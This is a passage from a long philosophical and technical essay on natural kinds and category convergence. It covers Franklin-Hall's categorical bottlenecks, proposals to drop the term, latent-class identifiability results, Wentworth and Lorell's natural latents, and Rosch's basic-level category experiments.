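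Another realist reply is that the world shapes both our priorities and the natural kinds, so the match between them is no accident. Franklin-Hall objects that the only reason to accept this idea is that it would answer her argument. Scientists' priorities come from curiosity, practical needs and habits of perception, and the universe would have to be astonishingly complex for its deep structure to make all of these match the natural kinds. She may dismiss the idea too quickly, because Quine's evolutionary account gives some reason to think that the world shaped what animals notice. But natural selection would have favoured an interest in poisonous berries and predators, which hardly explains why chemists care more about some properties of atoms than others.

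Realists could also identify kinds by a general principle, such as Boyd's theory of property clusters, instead of inferring them from the categories of science. They could then correct for any distortion caused by scientists' priorities. Franklin-Hall thinks the same problem would return, because philosophers' priorities affect which principle they accept. Philosophers of biology generally want species to be natural kinds, and because species have no strict essences, these philosophers are attracted to a theory that does not require such essences.

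Pluralists seem to have a better reply. They can accept all four premises but deny that the match requires luck. If nature contains many cross-cutting kinds, scientists with very different priorities can each find some of them, as florists and vets do. Franklin-Hall says she cannot calculate how lucky scientists would have to be, because that depends on how many ways there might be to divide the world into natural kinds and how likely each is. But the pluralist reply makes "natural" exclude much less. If success by one's own standards were enough, even kinds with a single member could be natural. Pluralists can avoid this by requiring a causal cluster, but Franklin-Hall could then ask why we should trust that requirement.

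### Categorical bottlenecks

Franklin-Hall concludes that natural kinds depend on inquirers, but she does not want them to depend only on us. She begins with the simple view that natural kinds are the categories that best serve human aims. On this view, species are natural kinds because they are useful to birdwatchers, geneticists and people who track diseases. It would also follow that if people had only ever wanted to pick out three ceiling fans and a particular geranium, those four things would have been a natural kind. She excludes such cases by counting only scientific aims, such as prediction and explanation.

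She argues that inquirers with different scientific aims will often share categories, partly because features cluster in the world. This clustering is why Ludwig's classifiers could agree about jaguars while using different criteria.

The other fact is that many systems contain the same kinds of parts. Snails and seals both have neurons, which differ in many ways but share a tendency to release signalling chemicals when certain signalling chemicals reach them. This shared tendency is why neurons contribute to many different behaviours. A biologist who wants to know how a snail withdraws into its shell and one who wants to know how a seal steers under water both need the category "neuron". Franklin-Hall calls this reuse of parts the universe's "multi-use" architecture. It strengthens the case for convergence because clustering explains only how learners who classify the same things can agree,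 whereas reuse gives learners who study different systems a reason to acquire the same category.

But neither fact ensures that all scientific aims lead to the same categories. Some inherited features of the immune system vary so much within a species that an animal may share them more closely with members of another species than with some of its own. Tooth wear can depend on local conditions, so two species in the same place may show similar wear, while members of one species in different places may show different wear. An inquirer who studied only the effects of these features would do better with categories that cut across species. Such an inquirer would have to be very specialised, though, because anyone who also wanted to know the teeth's original shape would have a reason to learn about species.

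Franklin-Hall does not want natural kinds to depend on which specialists happen to exist, so she defines them as categorical bottlenecks. These are categories that serve actual inquirers well and would also serve most "neighbouring agents", whose scientific aims and mental abilities differ somewhat from ours. They are bottlenecks because inquirers with many different purposes arrive at them, though a category need not be the best possible one for each inquirer. An inquirer who has all our aims except an interest in wombats is a close neighbour, while one who studies only how fast animals move is more distant. Some neighbours may be our own descendants, so bottlenecks have a good chance of remaining useful as scientific interests change.

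She thinks her definition is correct because it best fits our considered commitments about natural kinds, not because it describes a fact that holds independently of us. We can discover these commitments by reflection, so we do not need luck to find the right definition.

In *Letting go of "Natural Kind"*, Ludwig (2017) uses bottlenecks to explain why only some categories recur across cultures. The Kalam of New Guinea have a category, *yakt*, that includes all birds except cassowaries, which are large and flightless. The anthropologist Ralph Bulmer argued that the cassowaries' appearance and behaviour do not fully explain why the Kalam exclude them. The Kalam treat killing a cassowary much like killing a person. Hunters must not shed a living cassowary's blood, so they use blunt weapons, and after a kill they avoid important crops for a month. Ludwig counts *kobtiy*, the Kalam category for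 cassowaries, as a bottleneck, but not *yakt*. Zoologists can recognise cassowaries without sharing these customs, but they have no reason to exclude cassowaries from the birds.

Maya farmers in Yucatán distinguish two soils that an international classification system puts in the same group. They grow maize, beans and pumpkins in rotation on *ch'och'ol*, and mostly grow chillies and sweet potatoes on *chichlu'um*. Ludwig argues that the farmers' categories are far from arbitrary, since they help to predict which crops will do well. But the categories would be of little use to an inquirer who didn't farm in a similar way on similar land.

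### How far bottlenecks explain agreement

Franklin-Hall assumes that all inquirers describe things by their ordinary properties and not by predicates like "grue", and admits that this is hard to justify. She needs the assumption because her account relies on clustering, and whether things cluster depends on which features we use to describe them. Her account therefore gives us some idea of what to expect from learners with different aims, but not from learners who start with different features.

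The account also lets us decide who counts as a neighbour, as Franklin-Hall accepts. Suppose a category would serve nine of the ten inquirers nearest to us, but only forty of the nearest hundred. It is a natural kind if we consider only the nearest ten, but not if we consider the nearest hundred, and only our own preferences determine where we stop. A very different inquirer could apply the same definition to its own neighbours and get a different list of natural kinds. By definition, a bottleneck category would serve most inquirers who are fairly similar to us, but we cannot infer from this whether it would serve inquirers who are less similar.

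Natural kinds, defined in this way, also cannot explain why inquirers share categories. Biologists with different aims all use the category "neuron", and we might want to explain this by saying that neurons are a natural kind. But if a natural kind is a category that would serve a range of inquirers, this comes close to saying that biologists share the category because inquirers like them would share it. Franklin-Hall avoids this circularity by appealing to clustering and reuse, but a cluster theorist could cite the same facts without adopting her definition.

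In *Less Work for Theories of Natural Kinds*, Slater makes the related complaint that the bottleneck account does not tell realists what in the world scientific categories are about, which is what they want from a theory of kinds. In *Scurvy and the Ontology of Natural Kinds*, Magnus (2023) defines natural kinds as categories that inquirers need in order to succeed. This is close to Franklin-Hall's view, but Magnus thinks that we must also ask what makes those categories necessary.

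Magnus uses the history of scurvy to show why this matters. In 1747 James Lind tried six treatments on twelve men with the disease, and the two who ate oranges and lemons did best. The British navy began issuing lemon juice to sailors in 1795, with great success. In 1860 it switched to West Indian limes, which contained much less vitamin C, and its methods of preparing and storing the juice destroyed most of that. Hardly anyone noticed, because ships had become fast enough to carry fresh food. Then scurvy devastated polar expeditions in the early twentieth century, when doctors mostly blamed the disease on spoiled food. People had agreed for decades that citrus juice prevented scurvy, but they did not know which property of the juice mattered, so they could not tell when it was missing.

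Vitamin C also shows how a learner can lack a human category without being mistaken. Most animals that need vitamin C make their own, and only a few, including primates, guinea pigs and fruit-eating bats, have to eat it. Inquirers who made their own and weren't interested in these animals' diets would not need the category "vitamin C". Magnus still counts it as a natural kind, because anyone who did study human nutrition would need it. Convergence may often depend in this way on what learners investigate. We could then expect them to share a category if they study questions that require it, but not otherwise.

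### Proposals to drop the term

Philosophers disagree about which of these views are realist. Franklin-Hall classes Boyd and Magnus as anti-realists, but Magnus points out that both call themselves realists. Chakravartty (2022) argues in *Last Chance Saloons for Natural Kind Realism* that theories centred on usefulness to human inquirers are defensible but fit conventionalism better than traditional realism. Several philosophers have concluded that we should stop using the term "natural kind". Goodman preferred "relevant kinds". Hacking argued in 2007 that the whole tradition was in disarray because philosophers were applying the term to whichever classifications they most admired.

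Ludwig agrees with Hacking but does not think the theories are useless. He considers four of them, including Slater's stable clusters, Khalidi's causal nodes and Franklin-Hall's bottlenecks, and argues that each describes a different way a category can be non-arbitrary. *Yakt*, for example, may be a stable cluster without being a causal node or a bottleneck. Once we know this, he argues, we learn nothing more by asking whether it is really a natural kind. The question is also harmful because it leads philosophers to treat the theories as rivals when they could use them together. *From naturalness to materiality* (Ludwig 2023) also quotes the philosopher Ingo Brigandt, who adds that the word "natural" obscures the role of human interests and of social processes for which people are responsible.

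Magnus replies that people are part of nature, and that we need some way to distinguish categories inquirers cannot do without from those they can adopt or drop as they please. Ereshefsky and Reydon (2019) also keep the term "natural kind" in *The Grounded Functionality Account of Natural Kinds*. In their revised account, a kind is natural if classifying things that way serves the classifiers' aims and does so because of something in the world. Ludwig objects that many researchers who study local classifications of plants and animals use "natural" more narrowly, for categories that unconnected cultures share.

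Stijn Conix and Pei-Shan Chi defend the term "natural kind" on practical grounds. They studied citation patterns and found that it connects philosophers who work on classification with one another and with empirical scientists. Ludwig answers that philosophers who were making no progress would cite one another just as often. But he concedes that dropping the term without a replacement could do more harm than good, and proposes "material kinds" instead. This term would cover any kind with some basis in the material world, without singling out a privileged few as natural.

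Slater presents a dilemma, due to Matthew Barker, for anyone who would replace a general concept with several narrower ones. If the narrower concepts have something important in common, that is a reason to keep the general concept, and if they don't, it is unclear why each deserves attention. Slater suggests keeping "natural kind" but expecting less of it. The term would apply only to categories that support many inductions, not to every category scientists find useful. For instance, laboratory workers have to learn what counts as a clean run of their apparatus, and although that category is not arbitrary, hardly anyone would call it a natural kind.

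Slater's narrower use of "natural kind" suits the question of convergence fairly well, because a category that supports many inductions is likely to be useful to learners with many different aims. But the argument for convergence does not depend on the term, because its premises are about causal clusters, successful prediction and shared categories. Someone who stopped talking about natural kinds would still have to decide whether those premises are true.

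## When two learners must recover the same categories

The third premise of the argument for convergence is that different learners who track causal clusters will arrive at the same categories. Ludwig's jaguar example makes this plausible but does not prove it. Statisticians and other researchers have proved several results of this kind, each under exact conditions. To apply them, we first have to restate property clusters as a statistical model.

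### A cluster as a statistical model

An imaginary island has two equally common kinds of beetle. In the first kind, 90% of the beetles have spots and 90% are active at night. In the second, 10% have spots and 10% are active at night. Within each kind the two properties are independent, so a spotted beetle of the first kind is no more likely to be active at night than an unspotted one.

Across all the beetles, having spots is strongly correlated with being active at night. Both properties occur in 41% of the beetles and neither in another 41%, while 9% have spots but aren't active at night and 9% are active at night but have no spots. If the properties were independent across the whole island, only 25% would have both. They are correlated because spots are evidence of a beetle's kind, and its kind is evidence of its habits.

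Statisticians call this a latent-class model. The kind is a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that explains why observed quantities are correlated. If kind *k* makes up a share πₖ of the population, the probability of any combination of properties *x*₁ to *x*ₚ is

P(*x*₁, …, *x*ₚ) = Σₖ πₖ P(*x*₁ | *k*) P(*x*₂ | *k*) ⋯ P(*x*ₚ | *k*).

The multiplication inside the sum expresses the assumption that properties are independent within a kind.

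The model fits much of Boyd's theory. No property is necessary for membership, since a beetle of the first kind may lack spots, and some properties can count for more than others. Finding spots on a beetle multiplies the odds that it belongs to the first kind by nine, while finding a property equally common in both kinds would not change the odds. Wilson and colleagues doubted that a general formula could settle membership. The model's formula answers a narrower question, because it gives the probability that a beetle belongs to a kind without explaining what makes it a member.

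Other parts of Boyd's theory do not fit the model. Boyd allows properties to sustain one another directly, as low mood and poor sleep may do in depression. Such properties would remain correlated among people with depression, but the model requires properties to be independent within a category. To meet that requirement, a learner would have to keep dividing the patients, perhaps by severity, until the correlation disappeared, and the resulting groups might not correspond to any distinct process.

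The model also contains no causes, so the two learners could use the same probabilities even though one attributed the properties of polymers to long chains and the other to clumps of small molecules. It also places every individual in exactly one class. This means there is always a right answer about how to classify a borderline animal, even if the learner is uncertain of it, whereas Boyd thought that for some animals there is no right answer.

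In *Informationally-Connected Property Clusters*, the philosopher Manolo Martínez restates Boyd's theory in terms of information and applies it to species whose members take several different forms. In other work, he argues that scientists increasingly recognise kinds whose properties don't help predict one another but matter because they occur together. Similarly, knowing the first digit of a lock's combination doesn't help a thief guess the second, but the thief needs both to open the lock. The results below give no reason to expect learners to agree on such kinds, because the results are about clusters in which some properties do help predict others.

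### Two properties or three

Suppose that a second learner knows exactly how often each combination of spots and night activity occurs on the island. This learner could still describe the beetles using different kinds. All three of the following models produce the percentages above, apart from rounding in the last:

| Model | Beetles in first kind | Spotted (first kind, second kind) | Active at night (first kind, second kind) |
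|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 90%, 10% | 90%, 10% |
| B | 50% | 100%, 0% | 82%, 18% |
| C | 40% | 99%, 17% | 99%, 17% |

Model B treats the spotted beetles as one kind and the unspotted beetles as the other. Model C has kinds of unequal size. No further observations of these two properties could show which model was right.

Counting the unknowns and equations explains why. A model with two kinds and two yes-or-no properties has five unknowns: the share of beetles in the first kind, and the frequency of each property in each kind. The data provide only three independent equations, because there are four combinations of properties and their percentages must add up to 100. A third property, such as horns, raises the number of unknowns to seven, but it also raises the number of combinations to eight, which gives seven equations.

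To see how the third property helps, suppose that in model A, 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second also have horns. Then 82% of spotted beetles are active at night and 82% have horns. If model B were correct, these two properties would be independent among spotted beetles, and about 67% would have both. In fact 73% do, so a learner with enough data can reject model B.

The same reasoning works for other numbers. Let π be the first kind's share of the population, and let *d*₁, *d*₂ and *d*₃ be the differences between the kinds in how common each property is. The covariance of two properties measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance, and in this model it is

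*c*ᵢⱼ = π(1 − π) *d*ᵢ*d*ⱼ.

Two properties have only one covariance, so a learner can't separate *d*₁ from *d*₂. Three properties have three, and combining them gives

*c*₁₂*c*₁₃ / *c*₂₃ = π(1 − π) *d*₁².

Given the corresponding formulas for *d*₂ and *d*₃, only π is still unknown. The learner can find π from how often all three properties occur together, and can then work out how common each property is in each kind. The only remaining choice is which kind to call the first.

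Counting equations and unknowns is not always enough to tell whether data determine a model's values. The statistician Leo Goodman described a model with three kinds and four yes-or-no properties. It has 14 unknowns and 15 equations, but enough of the equations are redundant that infinitely many sets of values fit the same data.

Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, prove a general result that avoids this trap. With *r* kinds and *p* yes-or-no properties, the data generically determine the model, except for the names of the kinds, if

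*p* ≥ 2⌈log₂ *r*⌉ + 1,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Two kinds need three properties, and fifteen properties are enough for a hundred kinds. The proof sorts the properties into three bundles, treats each bundle as a single property with many possible values, and applies a theorem about three-way tables by the mathematician Joseph Kruskal. "Generically" means that the exceptions make up a vanishingly small part of the range of possible models. In the beetle example, the method fails if one of the three properties is equally common in both kinds.

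Two learners who satisfied the theorem's assumptions would therefore have to find the same kinds even if they had never communicated. But the assumptions are strong. The properties must be independent within each kind, and the learners must know the exact probabilities, which in practice requires a great deal of data. The learners must also know how many kinds there are. Allman and colleagues call finding this number an important problem, but they do not consider it. It resembles the question of whether multiple sclerosis is one disease or two. With three properties, a learner who assumed three kinds of beetle instead of two would have eleven unknowns and only seven equations, and could fit the data in infinitely many ways. Observing more properties would help, but only if the properties really were independent within each kind.

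Other results relax different assumptions. Allman and colleagues extend their result to measurements such as length, without assuming that these follow a particular distribution. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) shows that learners that compare several classes of observations can recover hidden concepts if the classes are diverse enough.

### Natural latents

John Wentworth and David Lorell study how people could translate the concepts inside AI systems. In *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell 2025), they ask when one learner can be sure of translating a category into the terms of another learner's model without knowing what that model is. They do not assume that both learners use latent-class models or the same number of categories.

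Their two learners are Alice and Bob. Both observe the same two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and they assign the same probability to every possible pair of observations. But each explains the observations with a latent variable of their own, Λ_A for Alice and Λ_B for Bob. The theorem uses two conditions:

- **Mediation:** *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent once a learner knows the latent variable, which therefore accounts for all of the correlation between them.
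- **Redundancy:** a learner can work out the latent variable from *X*₁ alone, and also from *X*₂ alone.

A latent variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Temperature is the standard example. Two well-separated portions of gas in a sealed container at equilibrium have the same temperature, so a learner can find it by measuring either one. Once the learner knows it, the positions and speeds of the molecules in one portion provide almost no further information about those in the other.

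The theorem assumes that both learners' latent variables satisfy mediation. Under this assumption, Alice can be certain that her variable, Λ_A, is a function of Bob's, Λ_B, whatever Λ_B may be, if and only if Λ_A also satisfies redundancy. When it does, anyone who knows the value of Λ_B can work out the value of Λ_A.

A short proof shows that redundancy is sufficient. If Λ_A is redundant, we can calculate it from *X*₁ alone or from *X*₂ alone, and the two answers are always equal. If we fix the value of Bob's latent variable, Λ_B, then *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent by mediation, so the two answers are independent too. Independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so Λ_A has only one possible value for each value of Λ_B.

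Redundancy is also necessary, because Bob might use an unhelpful latent variable. He could use *X*₁ itself, as in Model B of the beetles, where having spots counts as a kind. This satisfies mediation trivially, since someone who knows *X*₁ can learn nothing more about it from *X*₂. For Alice's latent variable to be a function of Bob's, she must then be able to calculate it from *X*₁ alone. Bob could equally well use *X*₂, so she must be able to calculate it from *X*₂ alone too.

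The guarantee does not extend to calculating Bob's latent variable from Alice's, because his may contain far more information than hers, as it does if he uses the whole of *X*₁. Each learner can calculate the other's variable only if both variables are natural latents, in which case the two differ only in the names of their values.

### A rich cluster and a thin one

Few real categories meet the redundancy condition exactly, but Wentworth and Lorell show that an approximate version of the theorem holds. They measure errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. The redundancy error is how uncertain a learner remains about the latent variable after seeing only one of the observations. The mediation error measures the correlation that a latent variable leaves unexplained. If we know Bob's latent variable, our remaining uncertainty about Alice's is at most Bob's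 mediation error plus twice Alice's redundancy error.

The beetles show when this limit is low enough to be useful. Before anyone examines a beetle, the uncertainty about its kind is one bit, since the kinds are equally common. Suppose that every property is present in 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second, and that all the properties are independent within each kind. Seeing one property leaves a 10% chance of guessing the kind wrongly, and the remaining uncertainty is

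−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

With several properties, the best guess is the kind that most of them favour. The errors shrink quickly as the number of properties grows:

| Properties observed | Chance that the best guess is wrong | Average uncertainty about the kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.47 bits |
| 3 | 2.8% | 0.14 bits |
| 5 | 0.9% | 0.04 bits |
| 9 | 0.09% | 0.005 bits |

Now let *X*₁ be a set of nine facts about a beetle's anatomy and *X*₂ a set of nine facts about its behaviour. Alice's two kinds account for all the correlation between the sets, and either set alone is almost enough to identify the kind. If Bob's latent variable also accounts for all the correlation, it can leave at most about 0.01 bits of uncertainty about the kind, however strange it is in other ways.

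If each bundle contained only one property, the limit would be 0.94 bits, which is hardly better than knowing nothing. Bob might then use model B, and his category would leave 0.47 bits of uncertainty about Alice's. Learners who predict equally well can therefore use quite different categories when the cluster is thin, but not when it is rich.

Redundancy is much more plausible for bundles than for single parts. Nobody can recognise a dog from a single atom, as a comment on *Natural Latents: The Concepts* concedes, but a learner may recognise one from its skeleton or its behaviour. Slater's clique of friends works the same way.

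In *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell also ran a standard clustering program twice on four measurements of each of about 150 real irises, with different starting points. In each run, the uncertainty about which cluster a flower belonged to was 1.57 bits. Knowing its cluster in one run reduced the uncertainty about its cluster in the other to 0.22 bits, so the two sets of clusters were similar but not identical. This was an easy test of convergence, because both runs used the same program, flowers and measurements. Even so, the two runs did not meet the theorem's requirement that they make exactly the same predictions about new flowers, and Wentworth and Lorell had no way to allow for the difference.

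### Categories at several levels

A natural latent may be more detailed than the corresponding everyday category. Male mallards have green heads and a quiet, rasping call, while females have brown heads and a loud quack. If one observation is of a duck's plumage and the other is of its call, knowing that the duck is a mallard does not account for all the correlation between them. The natural latent has to include the duck's sex as well as its species.

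The proof of translation relies on redundancy in Alice's category and mediation in Bob's, which makes the theorem more useful for the question of convergence. If Alice can recognise mallards from either their plumage or their voices, any latent variable that explains the whole correlation between plumage and voice must determine whether a duck is a mallard, even if Alice's own category leaves some of that correlation unexplained.

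But broader categories such as "bird" are redundant too. Bob's model must contain enough information to recover all of them, so redundancy alone gives no reason to prefer one level to another. Mediation picks out the most detailed level that a learner can recover from both observations, though this may well be finer than the level at which people usually name things.

A more general theory, Sam Eisenstat's condensation, allows a learner to have many latent variables. In *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, Gillen and Chiang (2026) explain that each variable contributes to a particular set of observations. For example, a variable for cats in general could contribute to observations of jaguars and pumas, while one for jaguars would contribute only to observations of jaguars. A model scores well if the variables that contribute to a set of observations contain little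 more information than the observations themselves. A model that put all its information into a single variable would score badly on small sets of observations, because most of that information would be irrelevant to them.

If two learners' models both have perfect scores, each learner can calculate any of the other's variables from their own corresponding variable and the more general ones above it. Gillen and Chiang show that the agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case of this result. Condensation is better suited to a hierarchy of species, genera and families than natural latents are, but its guarantee is weaker. For example, Bob might need his categories for both jaguars and cats to reconstruct what Alice means by "jaguar".

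### Traits that vary by degrees

Jaguars and pumas are separate groups, but body size varies continuously. Two learners have much more difficulty learning exactly the same latent variable for a continuous trait than for a division into separate groups.

Suppose Alice and Bob each watch a different long run of tosses of the same coin, whose bias neither knows. The bias satisfies mediation perfectly, since it is the only reason their results are similar, but neither run reveals it exactly. If Alice could also see Bob's run, she would have twice as much data, which would halve the variance of her estimate. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) points out that this would give her about half a bit of information, however long the runs are. By contrast, once Alice has seen nine anatomical properties of a beetle, she can learn at most 0.005 bits about its kind from nine facts about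 its behaviour.

The same half-bit appears for pairs of measurements that follow a joint bell curve. As the measurements become more strongly correlated, each one is missing closer to half a bit of information about the simplest latent variable that explains the whole correlation. The problem disappears only if the measurements are identical. The *Introduction* to this series of results grants that the world as a whole does not follow a joint bell curve, but the coin example suggests that the difficulty is more general.

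Learners can do better if they settle for a rougher category. In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol tosses a coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. If every bias was equally likely, the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the first, because most coins are far enough from fair for the two batches to agree.

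The categories "comes up heads more than half the time" and "comes up heads more than 60% of the time" are therefore both nearly redundant, and nothing about the coin favours one threshold over the other. Similarly, two learners could both understand what "large" means for jaguars but set the threshold at different weights. We should expect learners to agree more closely on kinds with gaps between them than on divisions of a continuous trait.

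Even separate kinds rarely have exact natural latents. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) considers a fair coin toss that two observers record perfectly, so both can be certain of what they share. If one record has a 1% chance of being replaced by a random result, the records still share 0.955 bits of information on average, but there is no longer anything both observers can work out with certainty. The same is true of the beetles, because any combination of properties can occur in either kind, even if very rarely. Realistic predictions of convergence therefore have to rely on the approximate theorem.

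### What relabelling changes

Both of the theorem's conditions concern what someone could calculate from an observation, so the words a learner uses to record it make no difference. Suppose Alice records each emerald as green or blue, Bob records it as grue or bleen, and both note the date it was first examined. Either learner can then translate any record into the other's terms without losing information, so every probability and every natural latent stays the same.

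This removes one of Goodman's obstacles to agreement, because the learners don't have to begin with the same vocabulary and nobody has to prove that "green" is more natural than "grue". But if Bob left out the dates, he could not tell which of his grue stones were green. His observations would then contain less information than Alice's, and the theorem would no longer apply.

The learners must also divide the world into the same observations. Suppose Bob records whether each beetle is spotted, but instead of recording whether it is active at night, he records whether it is "spotted if and only if active at night", like the artificial predicate in Watanabe's theorem. His two answers contain the same information as Alice's. But within the first kind of beetle, the new property applies to 90% of the spotted beetles and only 10% of the unspotted ones. Bob's two properties are therefore not independent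 within that kind, so if he treats them as separate observations, Alice's kinds do not satisfy mediation.

If both properties belong to one larger bundle, such as everything Bob notices about a beetle on its first day in captivity, the strange predicate does no harm. Relabelling matters only when it mixes information from observations that the theorem treats as separate. The ugly duckling theorem showed that learners must weight some properties more than others. Here they must divide up their observations in the same way, which is a weaker but still substantial requirement.

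In *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, Wentworth proposes that learners would agree about which things are near each other in space and time. They could then treat distant places or different moments as separate observations. This is plausible for learners in the same physical world, though it does not settle how to divide the properties of a single animal. Goodman could also have defined a grue-like "place" as one valley before *t* and another afterwards. In *Condensation and relevance*, Demski (2026) notes that both condensation and natural latents start from a few variables the learners already share, and then show that further concepts must correspond.

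### Agreement on predictions

The theorem's most demanding assumption is that Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every possible observation, including those neither has made yet. A learner who projects "green" and one who projects "grue" do not meet this condition, because they disagree about emeralds that no one will examine until after *t*. The theorem can show that learners who agree about all emeralds have translatable categories, but not that the same evidence will lead learners to agree, which is what Goodman's puzzle puts in doubt.

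*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) shows that two learners can nearly agree on predictions, by a standard measure of agreement, without having nearly the same categories. Its example is a communication channel that carries a million-bit message. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, while Bob is almost certain that it is random noise. Each allows a chance of about 2⁻⁵⁰, or one in a quadrillion, that the other is right.

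By the standard measure, Alice's and Bob's predictions differ by only about 50 bits, because that much evidence would persuade either learner to adopt the other's view. Yet their natural latents differ by a million bits. Alice's is the whole million-bit message, since she can read it at either end of the channel, while Bob's is empty because he has nothing to explain.

Alice and Bob are far from agreeing in any ordinary sense, and a single test message would almost certainly show which of them was right. The example therefore gives little reason to worry about learners who can test their disagreements. The green-blue and grue-bleen learners cannot test theirs before *t*, however small a probability each gives to the other's hypothesis.

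Wentworth and Lorell partly fixed this problem by constructing the latent variable differently, redrawing each observation at random from the values that the other observations make likely. In the channel example, Alice and Bob then agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of the new variable implies about the messages, even though they still disagree about which values to expect. A similar guarantee holds for other cases, but it weakens as the number of observations grows.

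### Categories that a learner could use but does not

Even if all the assumptions hold, Bob may never use Alice's category. Suppose he predicts beetles' behaviour directly from a full record of their nine anatomical properties. His latent variable is then the record itself, which has 512 possible values. Alice can translate it into her two kinds by checking which kind most of the properties indicate. Bob could do the same, but the theorem does not imply that he ever sorts the beetles into two groups, has a word for either group or treats the division as important.

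Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that we should expect many learners to use natural latents anyway. A natural latent contains no more information than is needed to explain the correlation between observations, so it should suit a learner with limited memory or attention. The nine yes-or-no answers in Bob's anatomical record together provide about 0.99 bits of information about behaviour, and he could keep nearly all of it by remembering only the beetle's kind. Because natural latents can be recovered from several sources of information, they should also suit learners who cannot rely on any one source.

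This makes convergence more likely, but convergence depends on the learners' limitations as well as on the beetles. A learner with plenty of memory might gain little from the simpler category, and one whose goal depended only on small differences in anatomy might need the full record. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) argues that natural latents identify one important source of convergence but do not determine which concepts a particular learner will use, or whether it would keep them if its design or goals changed.

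The difference could affect what the learners infer from a new discovery. Suppose several beetles of the first kind turn out to be immune to a fungus. Alice would expect most other beetles of that kind to be immune, including those with unusual anatomy. Bob might expect immunity only in beetles whose recorded anatomy closely resembled that of the immune ones. Before that discovery, their predictions about anatomy and behaviour could have been identical.

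## Whether human categories follow causal clusters

The theorems about Alice and Bob apply to any categories that meet their conditions, but human categories might not meet them. If people sorted animals only by taste or price, two machines could find the same clusters of animals and still share no animal category with people. The fourth premise of the argument for convergence is that human categories are among those that learners get by tracking clusters. This is a claim about human psychology, and psychologists have been testing parts of it since the 1970s.

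### Kornblith's thesis

Kornblith (1993), in *Inductive Inference and its Natural Ground*, argues that people can learn by induction because their innate psychological capacities fit the causal structure of the world. Like Boyd, Kornblith thinks of natural kinds as stable clusters of properties. Howard Sankey explains that Kornblith asks what the world must be like for us to know it and what we must be like to know the world. Kornblith answers that properties cluster, so we can reliably infer some from others, and that evolution has given us concepts and habits of inference suited to such a world. Quine had already traced our sense of similarity to natural selection. Kornblith adds that human concepts presuppose that kinds exist.

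As Kornblith recounts, psychologists in the 1970s found that people draw confident conclusions about whole populations from tiny samples and hold on to beliefs after the evidence for them has been discredited. These experiments made human inference look much less impressive, but a tiny sample can be enough if the population is a natural kind. Suppose 90% of one kind of beetle have spots. Someone who looks at a single beetle of that kind and expects the next one to match it, spotted or not, will be right 82% of the time. If only half the beetles had spots, the same habit would be right half the time.

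Jumping to conclusions is therefore a good strategy only for people who can tell which groups and which properties support such conclusions. Kornblith's thesis implies that people can do this to some degree, and experiments can test that.

### The level at which people name things

Some combinations of properties occur more often than others. For example, animals with feathers are much more likely to have wings than animals with fur. In 1964 the anthropologist Edmund Leach wrote that a young child perceives the world as a continuum and learns from adults to impose a grid of named things on it. Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) replied in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* that this would be reasonable only if properties occurred in every combination equally often.

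Rosch and colleagues proposed that people prefer to categorise at a middle level, which they called the basic level. It is the most general level at which the members of a category still have many properties in common. Chairs share many properties, for example, while pieces of furniture share few. Kitchen chairs share slightly more than chairs in general, but most of what they share is true of other chairs too, so the narrower category adds little information.

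To test this, they asked 200 students to list the properties of things at three levels, with 20 students for each name. They counted only properties that at least six students listed, and seven judges then corrected the lists. The table gives the number of common properties for some of the categories, with averages for the two narrower levels:

| Broad category | Broad level | Middle level | Narrow level |
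|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture (chair, kitchen chair) | 0 | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| Clothing (pants, Levis) | 2 | 8.3 | 9.7 |
| Tool (saw, hack saw) | 3 | 8.7 | 9.2 |
| Tree (oak, white oak) | 10 | 11.0 | 11.5 |
| Bird (eagle, bald eagle) | 14 | 16.0 | 16.5 |

For artefacts, most of the common properties appear at the middle level, as predicted, but for living things they appear one level higher than expected. "Bird" and "tree" therefore behave like "chair" rather than like "furniture".

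People also name things at the basic level. When students wrote names under pictures, 1,595 of 1,618 answers were at this level, even when a broader name would have distinguished the pictures or only a narrower one could. Words alone do not seem to explain the preference. Three-year-olds asked to pick the two pictures of the same kind of thing were right 99% of the time when the pair shared a basic category, such as two cats, though they could correctly name the basic category in only 65% of cases. They were right 55% of the time when the pair shared only a broader category, such as a cat and a fish.

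These experiments are good evidence that everyday categories follow correlations among properties, but weaker evidence that the correlations are independent of people, because the students listed what they knew in words they already had. As a check, two more people examined 20 real examples of each of nine categories and produced almost identical lists, but they came from the same culture as the students. Rosch and colleagues held that wings go with feathers for any observer able to perceive both, but that a dog, with its keener sense of smell, must perceive other correlations. They expected the principle of forming categories to be universal, but not the categories themselves.

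Many of the categories also depend on human bodies. On average, the students listed almost 12 body movements that people make when using a particular type of furniture, such as a chair, but only one for furniture in general. A learner that never sat down could still discover that seats, legs and backs go together, because furniture makers keep copying designs that work, but it would have less reason to separate stools from small tables.

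A learner may need suitable features before it can find any of these clusters, and *REFRESH* (Sanborn, Heller and colleagues, 2021) suggests that people acquire some of their features from the clusters themselves. Adults can easily sort objects by size while ignoring colour, but three-year-olds struggle with categories that depend on a single property. The paper's computer model starts without separate dimensions such as size and colour. It learns to expect them because the members of many real categories vary more along one dimension than another, as bowls vary more in colour than in shape. This makes the choice of features somewhat less arbitrary, though the model still starts with a space that determines how far apart any two objects are.

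### How the preferred level varies

One student in the 1976 study had been an airplane mechanic. Most students listed few properties for airplanes, but the mechanic listed many more for particular types and pictured them from below, where the engines are. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) later found the same pattern in experts generally. In their own field, experts used narrower names as often as basic-level ones and sorted things into narrower categories just as quickly.

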